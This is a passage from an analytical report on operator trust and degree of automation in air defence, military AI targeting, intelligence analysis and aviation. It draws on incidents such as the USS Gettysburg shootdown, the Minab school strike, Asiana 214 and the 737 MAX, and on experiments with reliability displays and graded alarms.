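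Kahn and colleagues also give no error rate per track or engagement, so their comparison can't show which service's approach is safer. The missions differed too, since the batteries were watching for ballistic missiles and Vincennes was in a sea battle. A better test would give Army and Navy crews the same simulated tracks, some with wrong labels, and have each crew work under both services' procedures. The comparison does establish that two organisations can buy similar equipment and use it differently.

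### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group in the Red Sea. US aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Shortly before 2 a.m., an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft was coming in to land on the carrier. Gettysburg's crew mistook it for a cruise missile and fired a missile at it. Both aviators ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers picked them up.

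About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18F that was coming in to land. The jet's pilot accelerated and kept a hand on the ejection handle as the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation at length. Almost every source of information that could have corrected the mistake was impaired.

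| Source | Its condition that night |
|---|---|
| The cruiser's main radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the engagements, because a helicopter was landing |
| IFF | Not working, after frequent intermittent faults |
| Link 16, a data link that shares positions and tracks | Repeated losses in the preceding days and hours |
| The radar aircraft overhead | Problems with its own radar |
| Voice calls to cease fire | Ignored or unheard |

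Several sailors told investigators that the ship's IFF often had problems, including out-of-date returns on the display and replies that did not match tracks shared from other units. Yet the people on watch during the shootdown did not know that it was down, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. To interpret a missing reply, they needed to know the equipment's condition at that moment, and a general belief that it was unreliable was not enough.

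The crew also had reasons to doubt that the aircraft were missiles, since they were approaching their own carrier to land and people were calling for a ceasefire. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that he had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Judging him on all the available information is a demanding standard, because investigators have months to assemble what a captain must gather from several people in minutes. But it seems fair to expect him to have known whether IFF was working.

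U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training between the cruiser and the group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means speaking up, firmly if necessary, when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The cruiser, Gettysburg, had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. Its crew had not helped plan the attack on Yemen, which probably made it harder for them to anticipate where returning aircraft would be.

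The Navy's short summary omits the equipment faults, which matter for deciding what to fix. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives. Repairing IFF would probably have prevented this shootdown on its own, but equipment will fail again, and someone will have to notice the failure, tell the captain and insist on another check before firing.

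### Experience with AI

Familiarity with AI doesn't steadily improve people's judgement of it. Kahn and colleagues note that people who know nothing about a technology may fear and reject it, while those who know a little may be overconfident in it.

In a 2024 experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from a person or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little more experience tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced.

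The participants were members of the public, not operators, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The result is a reason to be wary of short courses that make people feel familiar with AI, but it doesn't show how a trained air-defence crew would behave. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing a particular system. An expert programmer on Gettysburg would have been no more likely than anyone else to know that IFF was down without being told.

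### A chatbot's error in an intelligence report

Air-defence crews know which machine produced the label they see, but people who read an intelligence report may not know that a machine helped write it.

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the US military had circulated an intelligence report that spring, during the war with Iran, saying a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four unnamed sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The officials found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which had misidentified the material.

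The analyst then used AI a second time to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. This may have done as much harm as the original mistake. Readers take that format as a sign that an analyst has weighed the sources, so it misled them about how the claim was produced. They could not adjust their trust in the chatbot because they did not know they were relying on it. A note identifying which statements came from a chatbot, with links to the original intelligence, would have shown them what to check first.

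The officials also had more time than a Patriot crew. A ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so spending a few hours reading the original cargo information would rarely let it escape. Someone eventually did check and caught the error, but apparently only after the operation had begun. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that, according to intelligence experts, the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

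The account depends on anonymous sources, and one source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is an opinion about what China would have done. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* reports that US Central Command, which oversees forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

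### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 168, most of them children. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications.

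The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A week earlier, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would be published after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Most of what is public about the investigation therefore comes from officials speaking to reporters, and the evidence is much stronger on some points than others.

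| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The site had been a school for years | Satellite images, and the school's own website and social media |
| The intelligence used for targeting still listed it as military | Officials' accounts to several news organisations |
| An analyst noticed changes in 2019, but the note did not reach the targeting database | Officials' accounts |
| Staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence | Officials' accounts to Bloomberg |
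| Maven recommended the school as a target | A Bloomberg report, with no published record to confirm it |
| Someone looked at recent images before approving the strike | Not known |
| Maven had access to information that would have revealed the error | Not known |

There is strong evidence that the targeting data was outdated. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that there were also separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, and that the analyst recorded the changes in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes a similar account to the Los Angeles Times, although the two newsrooms may have spoken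 to some of the same officials.

AI's role is less clear. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame because they had supplied Maven with old data. That may explain the original error, but it doesn't settle whether Maven made the error harder to catch. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites Bloomberg's report that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

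If both accounts are right, staff would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were current, when the system had no such warning and the company did not consider providing one its job. This would be a failure of trust calibration even if every part of Maven worked as designed. Military Times also reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but this figure has little bearing on Minab, where the main error was in a database entry, not in spotting an object in an image.

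After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything inconsistent or disqualifying, according to a source who spoke to Bloomberg. These tools could help if they search separate records, including notes like the analyst's from 2019. If they search only the database that contained the error, they will find no inconsistency. Staff may also rely on the absence of a flag, so the people approving targets need to know which records the tools have searched and how recent those records are.

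### Speed and nominal approval

The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. US commanders argue that AI helps staff process large amounts of information quickly while people keep the final decision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In the doctrine, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and says that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

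Software also applies the same rule to every target, whereas people get tired and disagree with one another. The Vincennes case shows that a correct machine can be safer than a frightened crew. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes, so one that accepts old database entries will accept them wherever the records are out of date.

Speed is much easier to justify when the target is an incoming missile than when it is a building. A missile may arrive before anyone can check its label, but there is time to check a fixed site such as a school beside a naval base. If one analyst needs four hours to review a site's history and recent images, reviewing 1,000 sites would take 500 eight-hour shifts. That is a large job, but manageable if it starts months before a war. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. They also mentioned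 cuts to the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

Critics say that human approval can become a formality under such conditions. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon responds that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't answer the objection, because someone also approved engagements in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

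The approval rate doesn't show whether officers examined the targets, since an officer who approves 990 of 1,000 may have examined all of them or none. The military could test this in an exercise by including targets it knows to be wrong, such as a school still labeled as a military site, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Even careful reviewers will probably approve the school if they see only the database entry that the software used.

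### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and those who use the weapons must comply with the law of war. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Certain crew-supervised systems do not need this approval if they defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, the kind of work Patriot and Aegis do.

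The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023). It also doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so saying that it requires "a human in the loop" overstates the policy.

Its application to a platform like Maven is less certain, because Maven recommends targets and other equipment fires at them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that a new definition would be needed to treat the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update to the existing definitions. Widening the definition would make sense if the aim is to govern decisions about force, because the error at Minab happened before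 anyone launched a missile.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The new version was not public in late September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. The newspaper also cites a Washington Post report that US and Russian diplomats led last-minute changes to a draft UN text on autonomous weapons earlier that month. Anonymous sources said the changes removed a requirement that a person review AI-selected targets before an attack.

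## Giving automation more of the task, and what happens when it fails

Under a rule that a person must review each target before an attack, software finds and proposes the target and a person decides. Anyone who automates a task also has to decide how to divide the work between person and machine. The machine may only collect information, or it may do everything up to and including the final action.

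### Four stages of one task

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described four stages at which a machine can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Aircraft collision avoidance goes through all four.

| Stage | What the machine does | What the pilot still does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finds nearby aircraft and displays them | Works out which one is a threat, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it |
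| Analysing it | Predicts their paths and highlights the threat | Chooses a manoeuvre and flies it |
| Deciding | Commands a climb | Flies the climb |
| Acting | Flies the climb through the autopilot | Watches, and takes over if something is wrong |

A machine can also do more or less within a stage. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, uses a collision avoidance aid as an example. To help a pilot assess the situation, the aid could show all nearby traffic or only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. To help the pilot decide, it could either suggest "climb or turn left" or order a climb.

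The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. It is only a ranking, and some systems can't be ranked against each other. For example, an aid that does all the analysis but recommends nothing ranks neither above nor below one that does little analysis but suggests a few manoeuvres.

Wickens compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. According to this "lumberjack effect", a higher degree of automation helps more when the automation works and does more harm when it fails.

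### What 18 experiments found

Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two colleagues tested this prediction in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by measured result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the measured result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step. The table gives the average scores.

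| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The loss after a breakdown was also statistically significant, but the loss of situation awareness only just reached significance, even in a one-sided test. Situation awareness fell in five experiments and rose in two, while four showed no effect.

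The researchers used rankings because few of the original papers reported how large the effects were. They treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so the scores show how consistently automation helped or harmed people but not by how much. They also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor situation awareness. This makes it harder to use the results as evidence that poor situation awareness caused the errors.

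The meta-analysis is best known for its finding about the step from automation that analyses information to automation that chooses an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this step, the score for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the score after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure is less decisive than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance by hand after a breakdown, and both came from the research group of Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis.

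The experiment with pilots and icing supports the same conclusion, since wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response. It is therefore sensible for designers to be careful when automation starts choosing actions, but there is little evidence for a sharp boundary at that point.

### Why more automation might make failure worse

Wickens suggests several reasons why operators respond badly when automation fails. They may miss the failure through complacency, or notice it but not understand what the machine has been doing. People remember what they produce themselves better than what they only observe, so a pilot who chose the last three headings will probably know them better than one who watched the autopilot choose them. Operators may also understand the problem but have lost the skill to deal with it.

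Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm that was difficult to steer because operators had to combine views from three cameras. Some participants steered entirely by hand, some steered with the help of an orange line that showed the correct path, and others used an autopilot that followed the line. Participants practised for several hours with correct guidance and then did six trials in which it was still correct. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line and the autopilot led the arm towards a table, and the proximity warning also failed.

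Each step up in automation made routine work faster and more accurate. When the coordinates were wrong, results were worst with the autopilot, while the orange line did little harm compared with steering by hand. Participants who followed the line were still steering, so they had to look at where the arm was going. Those with the autopilot had to notice the danger and then take over. Wickens's model of where operators look predicted the size of the loss in performance, which supports the idea that much of it came from poor monitoring.

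An experiment that lasts a few hours can't show how skill fades over years. Most participants in the meta-analysis were students with little skill in the task to lose. If automation does erode professionals' skills, these experiments may understate the harm caused when automation fails.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant and its control room. The crews used a computerised system that helped them carry out operating procedures. Each crew worked once with manual procedures and once at each of three higher degrees of automation.

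Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The failure also stopped the automated procedure, because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew's best response was to close the block valve on the same line. The researchers then introduced a second problem, such as a leak or an electrical failure, and later an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Each time, the relief system operated again, creating a risk that the stuck valve would cool the plant too fast and let coolant escape.

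The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for 30% of the variation in scores (p = 0.01). The researchers measured situation awareness by asking operators after each scenario how important various process measurements had been, then comparing their answers with those of experts.

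### The dispute over what failed

The most serious objection is that the automation may not have failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, point out that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A proper test would have removed that system or made it recommend a wrong step. An aid that helps crews deal with a stuck valve might well be more useful if it does more of the task.

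Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of situation awareness, because an operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether better routine work came with worse responses to failure. The crews also reported feeling more "out of the loop" as the degree of automation rose.

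Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness most researchers use, accepted most of these criticisms in a 2024 commentary. She disagreed about what had failed, because automation that stops when it meets a broken valve is typical of real failures. But she argued that a questionnaire at the end of a scenario might record what operators had eventually worked out instead of what they knew when they needed to act. She also thought that crews would expect a fault after the first scenario and had too few competing tasks for automation to draw their attention away.

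Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had several problems to deal with at once. Some crews never discovered that they could close the block valve, and others discovered this late or did not do it again in the next scenario, so they had not learned a simple solution. This is a good answer to the claim that the task was too easy. Their defence of the questionnaire is weaker. They based it on an earlier eye-tracking measure that had agreed moderately well with an established test of situation awareness, but that agreement does not validate the questionnaire that replaced the eye-tracking measure.

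Another problem was that the study had eight crews, too few for a comparison between two conditions to have a good chance of detecting anything but a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, responded by adding data from two more scenarios. They again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), this time with an estimated 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. A large effect in those scenarios is therefore unlikely, but the results don't rule out a smaller one that could matter in a nuclear plant.

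### From students to professionals

The nuclear experiment is good evidence that more automation does not always make professionals worse at handling a fault in the plant. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when the automation itself gives a wrong instruction, which is where student experiments found the most harm, so both sets of results can be right.

Professionals may also learn when automation is likely to fail, which students in experiments usually can't. Experimenters often make automation fail at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Loft, whose commentary Skraaning and Jamieson quote, observed that automation in aviation and defence fails in particular conditions, and that operators come to know them. This is resolution, and it could protect an experienced crew from a failure that would surprise a student.

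Research described by Wickens suggests that automation failures can surprise professionals too. In the study, 48 people who had worked in air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to separate two aircraft. It gave perfect advice until it directed one into the path of a third. People resolved fewer conflicts when this happened, especially if they had no side view of the aircraft's altitudes. But the researchers did not test the failure of an aid that only analysed the traffic, so the study shows that a failure does harm, but not that a higher degree of automation makes the harm worse.

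Part of Endsley's evidence is a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents related to automation. She attributes 58% of them to operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that the problem affects real crews, but they can't show how the risk changes with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out all the flights on which automation worked or prevented an accident.

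Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments with one can't predict performance with the other. If so, results from one nuclear simulator would also be hard to apply to a ship or an aircraft. A more useful conclusion is that student experiments can identify dangers, but measuring the size of those dangers requires tests with the people and equipment concerned. Such tests would need more crews, a measure of routine work, and failures in both the plant and the automation.

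### What counts as an automation failure

Part of this dispute comes from differing definitions of "failure". In experiments, automation often simply stops, and the participant has to do the task by hand. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that defining failure this narrowly leaves out much of what happens in real accidents. They sort automation failures into four groups, and the 2024 exchange supplied several examples of these.

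| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation or an instrument stops working properly | Midwest Express 490, where ice on the instruments made the airspeed reading unreliable |
| Systemic failure | The automation keeps working in conditions it was not designed for, or hides another fault | Air Transat 236, where an active system masked a failing component |
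| Breakdown between person and machine | The automation enters a mode the crew do not expect, or has the wrong authority | Turkish Airlines 1951, where the crew faced an unexpected mode |
| Human or organisational slip | Someone switches the automation off by accident, or has had too little training | Eastern Air Lines 401, where the crew disconnected it inadvertently |

The groups overlap, since Turkish Airlines 1951 was also a systemic failure. The exact category may matter little to an operator at the time. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) argue that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them, and will see any lost support or wrong behaviour as a failure.

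The category of failure matters a lot to an experimenter, because people take over more readily from a machine that stops than from one that continues with bad information. Kanaan and Donmez, whose review Skraaning and Jamieson discuss, sorted 93 failures from driving research into the groups. They placed 82 under unexpected or hidden modes, so "the automation simply stops" does not fairly describe that field, although only two studies used a systemic failure.

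Skraaning and Jamieson also warn against making the definition too broad. If every bad outcome involving a machine counts as an automation failure, the term no longer helps anyone design a test. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, would instead focus on whether the crew can see what the automation is doing, including in accidents where it "performs as designed", a description that fits Asiana 214 well.

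### Asiana 214: a mode that no longer held the speed

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) records that three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people had serious injuries.

The aircraft had been too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode for changing altitude. Because the crew had set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, went into a mode that left the levers where he had put them. The 777's autothrottle can switch itself on if the aircraft gets too slow, but not from that mode.

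The speed kept falling. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away. At an ordinary descent rate of about 700 feet a minute, an aircraft takes about 17 seconds to descend 200 feet.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanaged descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor airspeed monitoring and the late attempt to climb away. It also blamed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not explained well enough. The board's acting chairman said the crew had relied too much on systems whose interactions they did not fully understand, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

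The autothrottle worked as its designers intended. A pilot who knew that it usually protected the aircraft's speed had good reason to trust it, but functional specificity meant also knowing the exception. A glance at the airspeed would also have revealed the problem, without any knowledge of modes. But pilots who think a machine is holding the speed have less reason to look than pilots who know they must control the thrust themselves.

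### The Boeing 737 MAX: acting on one wrong sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the nose seemed too high during manual flight. Each aircraft had two sensors for the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor read far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when there was no need.

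MCAS went through all four stages without the pilots. It took a reading, treated it as a sign of danger, chose a response and carried it out. The error occurred at the first stage, but became deadly because nothing checked the reading before MCAS acted on it. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a commentary by Dekker and Woods that describes this as "bad inputs to automated systems operating with high authority".

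The pilots could override MCAS with switches on the control column, but it acted again a few seconds after they stopped using them. To stop it, they had to recognise the problem and turn off the electric motor that moved the tail. Before the first crash, the pilots' manual did not explain MCAS. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crew had to divide their attention among several apparent problems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists faulty assumptions about pilots' performance among the management failures behind the crashes.

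The day before the first aircraft crashed, another crew flying it had faced the same fault, turned off the motor and landed. Recovery was therefore possible, but that doesn't make the design safe to depend on. An off switch is of limited use if the operator can't control the machine after using it. The crew in the second accident also turned off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not move the tail by hand.

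Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree, and limited how far and how often it can move the tail. A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one, so MCAS has to stay off. With a third sensor, it could normally keep operating on the two that agree. Both designs check the sensors before MCAS acts, and so before anyone has to recover the aircraft.

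### Who has the final say

Airbus and Boeing have traditionally handled disagreements between pilot and computer differently. In normal operation, the computers on an Airbus prevent the pilot from exceeding certain limits, such as those on bank angle and stall. On Boeing's computer-controlled airliners, the pilot feels resistance near a limit but can push through it.

A limit that the pilot cannot override can save an aircraft from a disoriented pilot, but a false sensor reading can make the computers impose it when they should not. A limit that the pilot can override lets the pilot respond to a false reading, but also lets a mistaken pilot exceed the limit. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two philosophies carry different risks and that neither is necessarily perfect. They recommend that manufacturers apply a philosophy consistently, especially when they upgrade an aircraft, and explain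 any departure from it.

MCAS departed from Boeing's tradition of giving the pilot final authority. Pilots who knew that tradition could reasonably expect to be able to overrule the automation, but MCAS kept repeating its command, and they did not know it existed. Saying that the pilot has final authority does not fully describe a system if the pilot must first identify what is acting and find the switch that stops it.

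### Where to stop automating

Designers can express the choice as a comparison. Suppose that a higher degree of automation brings a gain G each time it works, does extra harm H each time it fails, and fails with probability q. It is worth having when the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

(1 − q)G > qH, or q < G/(G + H)

If the gain from each successful use (G) is 1 and the harm from each failure (H) is 10,000, the automation must fail less than about once in 10,000 uses to be worth using. If operators can take over well enough to cut the harm to 1,000, about one failure in 1,000 is tolerable. Cutting the harm tenfold through better takeover therefore reduces expected harm as much as making the automation fail a tenth as often.

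This calculation depends on what counts as a failure. A manufacturer who counts only broken components will leave out cases like Asiana 214 and underestimate q. The count should include every time the automation does something unsuitable or fails to do what the crew reasonably expect.

When operators have time to choose a response and would have to take over if the automation failed, it is usually better to automate the analysis and leave the choice to them. For example, a control-room aid can show that liquid is accumulating in a tower, while the operator decides whether to stop the feed. Making such decisions regularly gives operators a reason to keep track of what the plant is doing, but it also makes routine work somewhat slower and less convenient.

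Automating the decision, and sometimes the action, makes sense when people can't respond in time, which is the justification for the F-16's ground-collision system. A system with that much authority needs independent evidence that the danger is real and a limit on what it can do if the evidence is wrong. MCAS originally had no independent evidence, and its limit allowed it to do too much.

An operator who may have to take over needs to know which function has stopped or gone wrong, what the machine has been doing, and which tasks are now theirs. They also need a control that works in that condition and enough time to use it. If noticing a fault takes 5 seconds, understanding it 10 and correcting it 5, a system that returns control with 8 seconds left has returned it too late. Designers should measure those times in a simulator with ordinary crews who don't know that a fault is coming, and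 include faults the automation doesn't announce. If the crews can't recover in time, the automation has to prevent or contain the failure itself, or stop at an earlier stage.

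## Displays that show reliability, sensor health and reasoning

Operators are better prepared to take over from automation if they already know when it is likely to be wrong. A display can help by stating how reliable an aid is, grading each alarm by how likely it is to be true, showing that a sensor has stopped working, or giving the reasons for a recommendation. These features address different errors, and a display that raises trust does not necessarily help operators catch any of them.

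### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian defence project on aids that help infantry soldiers tell friend from enemy. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target is "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder.

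The chance that an unknown target is hostile depends on who is in the area. Suppose 5% of friendly transponders fail. On a battlefield with 500 friendly soldiers, 500 enemies and no civilians, 525 people would give no reply and 95% of them would be enemies. In a village with 300 friendly soldiers, 100 enemies and 600 civilians, 715 people would give no reply and only 14% would be enemies. The device works equally well in both places, but a soldier who treated "unknown" as "hostile" in the village would usually be wrong.

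Signal detection theory gives a standard for how a soldier should use this information. Let p be the share of unknown targets that are hostile. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the soldier should fire only when what they see is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from an enemy as from anyone else. This threshold is about 1/20 on the battlefield and about 6 in the village. Both values should be higher if shooting a civilian is worse than letting an enemy go.

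Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used this standard to test whether telling people how reliable the aid is helps them. Their 24 participants identified targets in a simulation, with and without an aid whose reliability varied, and the researchers told half of them its reliability. Those who were told adjusted their willingness to fire more appropriately when reliability changed. The others found it difficult to work out the aid's reliability for themselves. Bryant adds that people's trust in the aid was related both to how reliable they believed it was and to how much they depended on it, but that these two were not closely related to each other.

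A later experiment in the project compared ways of showing the aid's reliability. People were better at telling enemies from friends when a symbol faded and broke up as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and its identification appeared together instead of in separate places.

Showing operators how reliable an automated system is can help, but how and where the information appears seems to matter. A figure on a separate gauge may have little effect. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) kept such a gauge in the corner of the screen while people used a simulated drone to look for potholes. When a storm cut the drone's reliability from 90% to 50%, people who had only the gauge increased their manual inspections from 15% to 22%, not a significant change. The storm was also obvious from the sound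 and the poor visibility. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that pilots made better use of an aid for dealing with ice when it continually updated its confidence.

Telling people about an aid's errors can also lead them to copy those errors. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Justin Hollands describes a later study of an automatic target detector. Participants who knew about the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias. But agreeing with the bias is not necessarily good calibration, because a soldier whose detector reports too many targets should demand more evidence before accepting one.

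### Alarms that show how likely they are to be true

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether a reading is just over the limit or far beyond it. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, uses different colours, sounds or words to show how likely the event is to be real.

The example device from the discussion of false alarms produces 590 alarms in 10,000 periods, and 95 of them are true. A second threshold, one standard deviation higher, would divide the alarms as follows.

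| Grade | Alarms | True alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 114 | 74 | 65% |
| "Possible" | 476 | 21 | 4% |
| Both together | 590 | 95 | 16% |

The grades give the operator more of the information the sensor already provided, without improving the sensor itself. They matter most when there is too little time to check everything. An operator who can check only 114 of these 590 alarms would find 74 real events by checking the "likely" ones, compared with about 18 by choosing at random. The grades make little difference if the operator has time to check all 590.

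Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested graded alarms with people who had to track a target while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. The alarm used either colours or synthetic speech to show how likely a signal was. These displays could improve how people divided their attention, and did not necessarily add to the demands on it.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded and ordinary alarms, with and without a way to check them. Participants with graded alarms trusted the system more, complied with alarms more and did better on both the alarm task and a second task. Being able to check alarms improved responses to both kinds. Checking hurt performance on the second task only with ordinary alarms, apparently because participants with graded alarms saved time by not checking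 everything.

The main danger is that operators will ignore the lower grade of alarm. In the example, 95 events trigger an alarm, but 21 of them trigger only a "possible" one. A plant that expects operators to ignore these alarms should consider whether it can accept missing those 21 events, and a plant that expects operators to respond needs to give them time to do so.

The labels can also mislead when the base rate changes. If events become ten times rarer, only 15% of the "likely" alarms will be true. Engineers would therefore need to check each grade against what operators find, which is difficult if the event happens once in several years.

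Likelihood is also different from the priority that engineers set during alarm rationalisation. A probable pump fault may be able to wait, while a possible gas leak may need checking immediately. A display that uses red for both "likely" and "serious" would make the two hard to tell apart.

### Showing that an input has gone

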